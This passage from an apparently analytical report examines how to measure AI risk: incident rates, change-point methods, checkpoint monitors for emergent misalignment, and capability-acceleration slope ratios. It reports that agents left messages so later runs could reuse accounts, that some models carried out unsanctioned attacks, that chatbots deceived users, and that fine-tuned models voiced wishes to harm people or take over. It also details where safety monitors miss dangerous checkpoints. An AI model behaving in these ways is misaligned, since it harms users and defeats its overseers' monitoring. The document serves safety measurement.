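However, the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. Mythos 5's 17 actions were also clustered in fewer runs than the about 14 expected if they had been spread at random. AISI says that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and that most came from one sustained line of activity. The evidence for a difference between the two models is therefore weaker than the 2% suggests.

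The runs in the denominator also limit what the rate can show. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe the task was impossible within the rules. If the corrected exercise were repeated in simulation on each new model, a rise in the rate would point to the model as the cause. In September 2026, AISI reported this kind of result, finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

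Developers can best calculate rates for ordinary use, since they hold the session logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse incident data that stay inside a company. When a developer publishes a rate of unwanted actions per session, readers need to know whether the monitor or the kind of work changed between versions. An agent that moves from answering questions to editing files has more chances to do harm in each session, so agent-hours or the number of commands might be a fairer denominator.

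### Counts without exposure

Of the two best-known public collections, the AI Incident Database counts alleged harms and near harms involving an AI system, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor counts events in which AI leads to harm and, separately, events in which it plausibly could. Neither has a denominator for converting counts into rates. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cautions that composite stories and accounts of potential vulnerabilities are also included, but describes even a database with some overcounting as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so many harms go unreported.

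Entries can represent very different amounts of harm. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry about a study that documented nearly 700 cases. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is also a single entry, covering more than 300 cases from July. Counting each entry as one incident would leave out nearly all of these cases.

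In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems deceiving users or pursuing goals that the users didn't want. From more than 183,000 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold. This is some evidence that growing attention doesn't explain the whole rise. However, the comparison doesn't account for growth in the use of agents, which could explain much of the remaining 2.9-fold increase.

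The same team's Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. Random variation can't plausibly explain this jump unless the incidents were heavily clustered. But according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), a case is counted only if somebody notices it, recognises it as significant and posts it on X, and software developers posted most of this year's cases. News of the Hugging Face attack, which happened the same month, may also have made users more likely to post. The rise shows that people are reporting more such behaviour, but not that the average session has become riskier.

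### Change-points in the AI Incident Database

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent, but Abraham and colleagues have run a change-point analysis on incident data. They used PELT, an offline algorithm that divides a series into segments by minimising the squared deviations from each segment's average plus a fixed penalty for every change-point. A higher penalty therefore gives fewer change-points.

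Collision reports for autonomous vehicles provide a check on the results from the incident database. Companies that test these vehicles in California must report every collision within ten days, and also report the miles driven. From January 2019 to February 2025, the monthly number of vehicle incidents in the database had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of reported collisions. PELT found three change-points in the database series and five in the collision series, but only two change-points coincided.

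Sparse data explain part of the mismatch. If the database had recorded a random tenth of all collisions, and the collision rate had been constant, the correlation would still have been only about 0.3. The change-points are also doubtful. Abraham and colleagues tuned the penalty so that the change-points lined up with known events, and the value they chose, 2.43, is so low that PELT would usually find at least one change-point in a series of the same length made of pure noise with a standard deviation of 1.

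When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, and PELT detected the change. But vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a spike in media coverage.

A rate per mile could be calculated only for December 2020 to November 2024, when the database recorded 39 incidents and the vehicles drove 23.4 million miles in California. The rate averaged 1.67 incidents per million miles and appeared to decline while the raw count stayed flat, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Thirty-nine incidents are also too few to reliably detect even a doubling of the rate, which takes about 69 across two equal periods. Some of the incidents happened outside California, so the incident count and the mileage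 don't quite cover the same driving.

Nobody knows the exposure for deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people. As a substitute, Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars that users had given to eight deepfake programs on GitHub, and they adjusted for media attention with Google searches for "deepfake". PELT then dated a lasting rise to March 2022, although the raw counts surged only in 2023. The break was still present after several changes to the model's settings. The end of the series depends more on the choice of denominator. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, a record for the series, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the programs had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal or the denominator had simply grown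 faster than the incident count.

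## Watching checkpoints during training

Incident counts arrive only after a model is in use. A developer can look for trouble earlier, while the model is still training, by testing its saved checkpoints. (Numbers about the developer with 500 prompts are again illustrative.)

A training run gives many more points than a series of releases, and the developer can test them all with the same prompts and the same judge. But neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, which fades geometrically with distance, the average of a long series has a larger variance than with independent points, by a factor of about

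(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.8 the factor is 9, so 90 checkpoints are worth about ten independent ones.

A run's metrics also trend from the first step, because fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) changes the model on purpose. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline will eventually signal if the metric keeps drifting upwards, even if the drift is harmless, so the developer needs to know how the metric drifts in a healthy run.

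Developers can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. This doesn't require generating replies or using a judge, so it is practical to do at every checkpoint.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the safety shift that researchers have followed most closely across checkpoints. It occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to express a wish to harm people and take over the world.

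In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment. On eight questions from the original study, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned replies 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. They also asked models to complete neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code and "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code.

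### From activations to a predicted rate

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that predicts the misalignment rate of a checkpoint from its activations. It works as follows:

1. Choose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, write five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and combine each with the same 30 questions.
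2. Give these prompts to the model before fine-tuning and record the activations in one layer at the last token of the input. Subtract the average for the contradicting prompts from the average for the expressing prompts, and scale the result to length 1. This is the trait's direction, d.
3. At each checkpoint, run 115 neutral prompts and average the activations to get h. The drift along a trait is (h − h₀)·d / ‖h₀‖, where h₀ is the same average before fine-tuning.
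4. Fit a regressor, a formula that predicts the misalignment rate from the seven drifts, to runs in which the rate is known.
5. Flag a checkpoint if its predicted rate exceeds 6%.

The known rate for each checkpoint came from one reply to each of 72 questions. GPT-4o judged the replies, and Nghiem and colleagues excluded refusals, incoherent text and stray code. If all 72 replies count, a checkpoint crosses the 6% line with its fifth misaligned reply. If the replies are also independent, a checkpoint with a true rate of 4% would be labeled "dangerous" 16% of the time, and one with a true rate of 9% would be labeled "safe" 21% of the time.

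They tried several values for the line on the calibration runs and scored the monitor's performance at each. A line at 5% scored very slightly better than one at 6%, but they chose 6% because it had about half the miss rate. The same line defines both a dangerous checkpoint and an alarm, so they chose the definition of danger partly because the monitor performs well with it. A developer who had set a tolerance in advance would have to retest the monitor at that tolerance.

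In the main test, with 36 runs on three new datasets, a random forest regressor (an average of many decision trees) missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. Accuracy depended on the choice of directions. Monitors using seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and those using seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%. A monitor based on training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, missed 47%.

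The monitor gave little advance warning. Among the 24 runs that became dangerous, it first signalled before the measured rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its advantage is that it takes less compute than generating and judging replies.

The other 12 runs stayed safe and produced no false alarms, but all of them used a dataset of number sequences that changed the activations only a little. They couldn't show whether the monitor detects harmful training or any training that changes the activations a lot.

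### Perfect ranking with the wrong threshold

Nghiem and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on two versions of a dataset about extreme sports. The answers in the original version endorse recklessness. For the other version, GPT-4o wrote safety-conscious answers to the same prompts. The researchers fine-tuned four models on each version with three random seeds, which gave 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the content of the answers.

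By the end of training, models trained on the reckless answers had misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, while those trained on the careful answers had rates below 0.5%. The careful answers still shifted the activations in Llama and Qwen 72% and 65% as much as the reckless answers did. The random forest nevertheless missed only 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

These pooled rates conceal large differences between models, especially with ridge regression, a simpler regressor that fits a weighted sum of the seven drifts.

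| Model | Ridge: dangerous missed | Ridge: safe flagged | Forest: dangerous missed | Forest: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0 of 26 | 7 of 52 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 52 |
| Mistral | 0 of 33 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 33 | 1 of 45 |
| Qwen | 8 of 8 | 0 of 70 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 70 |
| Gemma | 0 of 29 | 1 of 49 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 49 |

*Checkpoints in the 24 matched runs, from Nghiem and colleagues.*

With ridge regression, the monitor flagged every safe Mistral checkpoint, even though its AUROC for Mistral was 1.000. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen safe one, so every dangerous checkpoint ranked above every safe one. If, for example, the safe checkpoints all got predictions between 7% and 10% and the dangerous ones all got more than 10%, a threshold of 6% would flag every checkpoint, even though a threshold of 10%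 would make no mistakes.

For Qwen the predictions were too low. The AUROC was 0.993, almost as good, but the monitor missed all eight dangerous checkpoints.

An alarm fires when a prediction crosses a threshold, but AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. A study that reports only AUROC therefore doesn't show whether anyone could have set a working threshold in advance. Here, a threshold just above the highest prediction in the benign Mistral runs would have caught all 33 dangerous checkpoints.

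The random forest's threshold also missed more dangerous checkpoints when conditions changed. Rewording the system prompts in step 1 lowered the AUROC in the main test only from 0.989 to 0.984 but raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 8.8%. The main runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the AUROC was still 0.93, but the monitor missed 22% of dangerous checkpoints.

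A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Recalibrating it on that model's runs cut the misses to 16%. The original monitor never signalled for models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibration did not make it reliable for them.

Calibration also requires examples of the failure, which a developer who has never seen a model go wrong in that way doesn't have. In another test, the monitor was calibrated without any advice data and then had to recognise misalignment from harmful advice. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When the calibration runs also lacked the extreme-sports data, three of the four models had at most three dangerous examples left, and the monitor missed 68%.

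### When misalignment appears

If misalignment starts late in a run, a developer can avoid it by stopping early. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this on 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, usually with two seeds. At each checkpoint, they had both versions complete 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned if the insecure-code run scored significantly worse than the secure-code run.

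Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, and three other models did so with one. In these seven runs, the model had learned, on average, 93% of what it would eventually learn about writing insecure code by the last checkpoint without a significant difference. Stopping there kept at least 90% of the task performance in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

Training on reckless medical advice gave a much worse result. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of the task learning, and no stopping point prevented this while keeping 90% of the performance. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the model learns the medical task and misalignment together because the training and their alignment test both concern harm to people. Early stopping worked better against a side effect, a drop in scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common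 falsehoods. It prevented the drop in four of six cases while keeping 90% of the performance.

The difference between datasets also explains why no model below 70 billion parameters became consistently misaligned from insecure code, while Nghiem and colleagues produced misalignment in models a tenth of that size, mostly with harmful advice.

The figures for early stopping are probably optimistic, because a checkpoint counted as "safe" whenever the difference between the insecure and secure runs had a p-value of at least 0.05. By the end of training, one insecure run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points worse than its secure counterpart, but this did not count as misalignment because the p-value was 0.205. A smaller gap of 1.02 points counted for Qwen3-235B, whose scores were less noisy. A larger test would detect some of these differences earlier in training.

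Choosing the latest checkpoint that passes as safe makes this worse. With 500 replies per version, the developer in the running example has a 46% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. If two successive checkpoints both have the higher rate and the tests are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one checkpoint will pass as safe.

The stopping point also varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so reusing the first run's stopping step would have taken the second run past its last safe checkpoint. Stopping early may also only hide the problem, since the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts. Under the same prompts, however, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its secure counterpart.

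### Alarms on general training signals

Two recent studies ran CUSUM and similar detectors on signals from training. Neither measured a safety metric, so they are evidence about monitoring in general.

In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) studied signals that describe how a model's activations spread over different directions, using Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. (This is not the Wang who studied evaluation noise.) One signal, the effective rank, is roughly the number of directions in use. Researchers often treat a fall in it as a sign of damage. But when Wang trained the model repeatedly on the same eight examples, the effective rank ended at 329, compared with 175 in healthy runs, and the loss on new text was 75% higher than in those runs. A monitor that checked only for a fall in effective rank would have rated the worst model as the healthiest.

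Wang therefore ran ten CUSUMs, one in each direction for each of five signals. For each of three seeds, Wang split a healthy run of 300 steps into four branches. One continued as before, one had too high a learning rate, one used the eight repeated examples, and one switched to mathematics problems. Wang set the baselines and thresholds on the healthy branches of two seeds and tested them on the third, rotating through all three.

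The monitor detected all nine damaged branches within 10 to 60 steps, but it signalled earlier than the loss on held-out text in only one of them. That comparison favours the loss, because Wang also used the loss to define damage. The monitor also gave a false alarm in every healthy test branch, after 60, 460 and 450 steps, even though the thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations.

The CUSUM raised a false alarm because healthy seeds differed from one another by more than the noise within one run. One rank signal was about 814.2 in one seed and 812.9 and 813.1 in the other two, with a standard deviation of only 0.5, so the first seed was constantly about 2.4 standard deviations above its baseline. After subtracting the CUSUM's allowance of 0.5, each check added about 1.9 to the total. At that rate, the total would cross a threshold of 12 at the seventh check, or after 70 steps, and the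 actual alarm came at step 60. Raising the threshold to 20 would have delayed the alarm by only about four checks.

Measuring each branch from its own value at the split removed this false alarm, but the other two healthy branches still triggered alarms, after 140 and 240 steps. The switch to mathematics made the model worse at general text and better at mathematics, as intended. The alarm correctly detected this change but could not show whether the developer should stop training.

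In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) studied small image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers. A simulator generated the pictures from three known quantities, so Kakati could measure at each checkpoint how well those quantities could be recovered from the encoder's output. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, recovery improved at first and then dropped abruptly. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling, and the declining runs scored better than the healthy ones on eight of eleven signals that need no labels.

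Kakati applied CUSUM, an exponentially weighted moving average and Page–Hinkley (a relative of CUSUM) to each signal. The best of the 33 detector–signal pairings caught 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs (passes through a training set) of onset, and also raised alarms in some runs without a decline. Because Kakati picked them after seeing the results, they would probably do worse on new runs. Other detectors might do better, and the results may not carry over to language models. But a more sensitive detector would not solve the main problem, which is that most of the signals were moving in the direction that normally means progress.

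### Setting a baseline

The number of healthy runs matters more here than the number of checkpoints, because seeds differ from each other. A simple way to respect this is to treat each run as one observation, namely the highest value that its CUSUM reaches. Suppose the developer computes this for R healthy runs, with a centre line and scale taken from other runs, and uses the largest as the threshold. If a new run is also healthy, each of the R + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest value, so the chance of a false alarm is

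1 / (R + 1)

That is 25% with three runs and 5% with 19. Dependence between checkpoints doesn't matter, because they aren't treated as separate observations. The calculation requires runs of the same length and a signal that moves in a known direction when the model gets worse.

The healthy runs should also resemble the run under test in everything except the harmful content, because harmless training can shift a safety metric too. In the calibration data of Nghiem and colleagues, nine Mistral checkpoints crossed the 6% line after training only on school mathematics. On the alignment test of Schreiber and Goldstein, GPT-4o scored 91.8% before fine-tuning, 90.4% after fine-tuning on secure code and 77.0% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The 13.4-point gap between the last two scores can be attributed to the insecure content. A comparison with the original model would also include the 1.4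 points lost after fine-tuning on secure code.

A developer who suspects a problem in a new dataset can have another model write harmless answers to 1,000 of its prompts, as in the extreme-sports experiment, and train on each version separately. Someone still has to check that the rewritten answers are harmless, because the comparison won't reveal the problem if the baseline has it too.

Finally, the developer should fix the threshold and test it on healthy runs that were not used to set it. By the formula for charts without alarms, the developer needs 59 such runs in a row without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of healthy runs give a false alarm. Each of Wang's branches took about 11 minutes on one graphics card, so 59 more would take about 11 hours. For a large model, that many runs would cost too much, and the false-alarm rate will stay uncertain.

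That uncertainty is tolerable if an alarm only triggers a better test. The developer could monitor activations at every checkpoint and run the 500 safety prompts on any checkpoint it flags. Even then, one bad reading is weak evidence, because Xu and colleagues' refusal probe once showed a drop of 11.5 points that did not recur. The final checkpoint should get the full battery even without an alarm, because a monitor with a badly placed threshold, like the ridge regression for Qwen, can fail to raise any alarm during a dangerous run.

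## Breaks in the trend of capability measures

Some developers check whether their models' capabilities are improving faster than before, as well as whether harm is rising. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic's concern is that very fast progress in fields such as weapons development, or in AI itself, could threaten international security. To apply the threshold, Anthropic looks for a change in the slope of progress by asking whether AI has doubled its pace, so that two years' worth arrives in one.

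### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark (a standard test of ability) seldom gives a long series, because within a year or two the best models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many benchmarks into one scale. The work comes from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

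score(m, b) = σ[α_b (C_m − D_b)]

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b controls how steeply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit gives comparable capability estimates even for models that share no benchmarks.

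Epoch publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. To study the trend, Epoch usually keeps only frontier models, those that set a new record when they came out. This leaves few data points, even for the whole industry.

### The broken line

The simplest model of a change of slope is a line with one bend:

y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − k)

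Here y is the capability score, t is time and k is the breakpoint. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it, and the two line segments meet at k. A slope ratio (b + c)/b of 2 means progress is twice as fast after the breakpoint.

If the analyst knows k in advance, this is ordinary linear regression. Usually the analyst doesn't, and instead tries many values of k and keeps the one that gives the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), the total squared distance between the points and the line. A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the analyst needs a penalty for the extra flexibility. Two common information criteria provide one:

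AIC = n ln(RSS / n) + 2p

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + p ln n

Here n is the number of points and p is the number of parameters, and a lower value is better. A straight line has two parameters and a broken line has four, including k. With 17 points, the broken line's penalty is larger by 4 under AIC and by 5.7 under BIC.

Ordinary significance tests produce too many false alarms when the analyst has searched for k. A standard test of c is based on how often noise would produce so large a bend at one given date, but the analyst has looked at every date and picked the most striking one. If the true trend is straight and the analyst searches the middle 80% of the series, a test at the 5% level finds a break about 20% of the time. To keep false alarms at 5%, c would have to be about 2.6 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96.

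The information criteria correct for this only partly, because they penalize k like any other parameter. With 17 points on a straight trend, AIC would select a broken line in more than a quarter of cases and BIC in about 15%. These figures are approximate and assume independent, normally distributed noise. A better check is to simulate many straight series with the same number of points and the same noise, run the whole search on each, and count how often it finds a break.

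### How soon a doubled slope shows

Ho and colleagues simulated models and benchmarks, made the models' capabilities accelerate at a known date and scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. One simulation had 600 models over ten years. They estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, fitted a piecewise linear trend to the frontier and raised an alarm if the ratio of the slopes exceeded a threshold.

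With moderate noise, the method detected a doubled slope within two to three months if every model accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

However, the method also raised an alarm in an average of 38% of series with no acceleration, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of acceleration by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. An analyst who had given acceleration a 10% chance should then raise that estimate to about 23%.

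The high false-alarm rate probably also explains the fast detection. Soon after a supposed break, the second slope depends on very few models, so noise can easily push the ratio over the threshold. Ho and colleagues were surprised that the size of the acceleration hardly affected the detection time, but this would be expected if noise causes many of the alarms. They call their method ad hoc, suggest that sequential tests might do better, and recommend using an alarm only as a reason to investigate.

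### The break in 2024

On real data, the method of Ho and colleagues placed a break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their original scale. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of 2.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis on its index with models from December 2021 to December 2025, which gave 17 frontier data points. It tried 5,000 possible breakpoints, and one on April 8, 2024 fit best. Growth rose from 8.3 index points a year before that date to 15.5 after it, an increase of 85%, although Epoch's headline figure is 90%.

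The broken line had a lower AIC than the straight line (43.6 versus 48.8) and a lower BIC (47.0 versus 50.4). These values imply that the break reduced the squared error by about 40%. If Epoch had known the date of the break in advance, the probability of so large an improvement by chance would have been about 0.7%. Allowing for the search for the date raises this probability to roughly 4%, which is still evidence of a break, but much weaker.

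Epoch also drew 2,000 new samples from its data, with replacement, and the broken line had the better AIC in 90% of them and the better BIC in about 80%. These percentages are limited evidence of a real break, because any accidental bend in the original data tends to reappear in the samples. The samples are more useful for showing how imprecise the estimates are. The 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

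A second measure gives some support. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Epoch also found a 40% acceleration in this series, dated to October 2024. The two series aren't independent evidence, though, because they cover many of the same models.

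### A bend or a jump

A broken line can bend, but it can't jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, including some that allow other shapes:

- a straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models
- a broken line, if BIC preferred it to a straight one
- a line whose slope grows with the logarithm of time
- a quadratic curve
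- a power law
- an exponential curve
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

Reasoning models are models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024.

Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured the errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated both steps. This guards against overfitting when searching for a breakpoint, because a curve that bends to follow noise in the early data will predict the later data badly.

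The comparison covered the capabilities index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. The separate lines did best on the first three. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data don't settle whether there was a sudden break. Epoch presumably chose to treat reasoning models separately because it already knew how well they had done, and cross-validation doesn't fully remove that hindsight.

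A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 scores best. Epoch suggests that developers' recent training has not focused on tasks with resources as limited as WeirdML's. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison has little power to detect a break. Epoch also warns that the three accelerating measures mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on other tasks.

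A broken line has to join its two pieces, so it tends to misdate a change that was really a jump. In an update with data from September 2026, Epoch AI put the trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in February 2024, seven months before that release. A jump in September 2024 therefore pulls the estimated breakpoint to an earlier date, which may be why the best fit put the break in April.

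### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic applied the same idea to its own models in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests.) By then, the model had reached the top of many of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous research abilities, so Anthropic introduced a measure of acceleration, the slope ratio. It works as follows:

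1. Combine scores for about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Estimate each model's capability as Epoch does. Anthropic calls the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI.
2. For each Anthropic model, keep only the settings that gave the highest score. Drop every model that did not set a new record.
3. Choose a breakpoint at one of the three models before the newest.
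4. Fit a line in two pieces and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

Anthropic repeated the calculation for all three breakpoints and got ratios of later to earlier growth between 1.86 and 4.3. The lowest ratio comes from a break at Claude Opus 4.5, where growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump. If the limit is a doubling, whether the model exceeds it depends on which breakpoint is used.

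Mythos Preview's own score is also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for it, so only a few hard ones help measure its capability. Anthropic refitted the scores 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the resulting error bars were large. They show how much the score depends on the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic names as its greatest uncertainty, but they don't include the ordinary variation between releases.

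To check whether the ratio always makes the newest model look like a break, Anthropic also repeated the fit for each earlier release, using only the data available on that date. This is a good test because a measure that showed a break at every release would be useless. Anthropic concluded that its models' progress had accelerated, but that nobody could yet know whether the new trend would continue.

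### Why Anthropic did not credit AI with the bend

A steeper slope doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic traced the gains to advances by human researchers. The people involved said in interviews that the AI models of the time had given them little help. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are commercially or scientifically sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

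The ratio is also a lagging measure. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, whereas the threshold concerns how much Mythos Preview itself could help build its successors. The bend is therefore not evidence that Mythos Preview meets the threshold. A developer who waits for the slope to change will also detect an acceleration only after the model responsible has helped to build another one.

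The third reason concerns productivity. In a survey, technical staff estimated how productive they were with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. Research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, so Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. It calculated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. That conclusion depends on the staff's estimates of their own productivity and on an assumption about how much progress extra research labour produces.

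Finally, early claims that the model had made major discoveries by itself turned out to be weaker when Anthropic investigated them. Sometimes the model had competently carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, since it followed up on the positive claims but not on cases where people might have overlooked the model's contribution.

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. It was less confident in this judgment than it had been for any earlier model. The slope ratio had little influence on the decision.

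### METR's review

In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier version of the argument, in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and found the evidence inadequate to show that the risk was very low. That report covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models and did not include the slope ratio for Mythos Preview.

Many of METR's objections concerned a staff survey. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. These objections don't automatically apply to the productivity survey in the later system card, but that survey shares the basic weakness of relying on people's beliefs about their own output.

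METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it can automate all of it. A model that cannot replace a senior researcher might still speed up a whole team. This weakens arguments based on what a model can't do and is a good reason to measure the pace of progress directly.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. This evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR recommended that Anthropic also report indicators that would give earlier warning.

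Outsiders can't check all of Anthropic's evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Risk Report relies substantially on non-public material, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Outsiders can apply the slope-ratio method to public scores, but they can't reproduce the published figures without Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

### The models after Mythos Preview

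Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was close to the old trend. In a statement quoted in the discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview with a line fitted to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, within the usual variation, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it.

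One commenter took this as a sign that Mythos Preview had not accelerated Anthropic's research enough to improve Opus. That is possible, but the two models came out so close together that Mythos Preview can't have had much time to contribute. Opus 4.7 is also weaker than the model released before it, so it does not continue the same series.

For that reason, Opus 4.7 didn't enter the slope ratio. The next model, Claude Opus 4.8, didn't either, because Anthropic (2026) concluded in its system card that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Leaving out weaker models is sensible if they are smaller or cheaper by design. But it also keeps a high ratio high until a stronger model arrives, even if many weaker models fall on the old trend line in the meantime.

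Epoch's public index has no score for Mythos Preview, but it includes the Claude models released around it. The last column of the table gives the slope between each model and the previous one.

| Model | Release | Score | Slope since previous model (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 150.0 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 155.0 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 155.9 | 5 |
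| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 157.7 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 162.5 | 145 |

*Scores from Epoch AI; slopes calculated from the unrounded scores.*

Fable 5 was a stronger model that happened to come out 12 days after Opus 4.8, so the jump in June doesn't show that progress became nine times faster. Over the whole period, the slope is 23 points a year with Fable 5 and 15 without it.

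A developer that is catching up with its competitors will show a steep slope even if the industry's frontier continues at the same pace, so even 23 points a year need not mean that the field had accelerated. Opus 4.5 was about four points below Epoch's trend for the whole industry when it came out, and Fable 5 was half a point above it. Epoch found that a straight line still described the industry's frontier well up to June 2026.

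### A slope from one new point

When the newest model is the only one after the break, the slope ratio depends heavily on the time since the previous model. Suppose the old trend rises by b points a year, the last old model lies exactly on it, and the new model comes out g years later and lies d points above it. The ratio is then

(b + d/g) / b = 1 + d / (b g)

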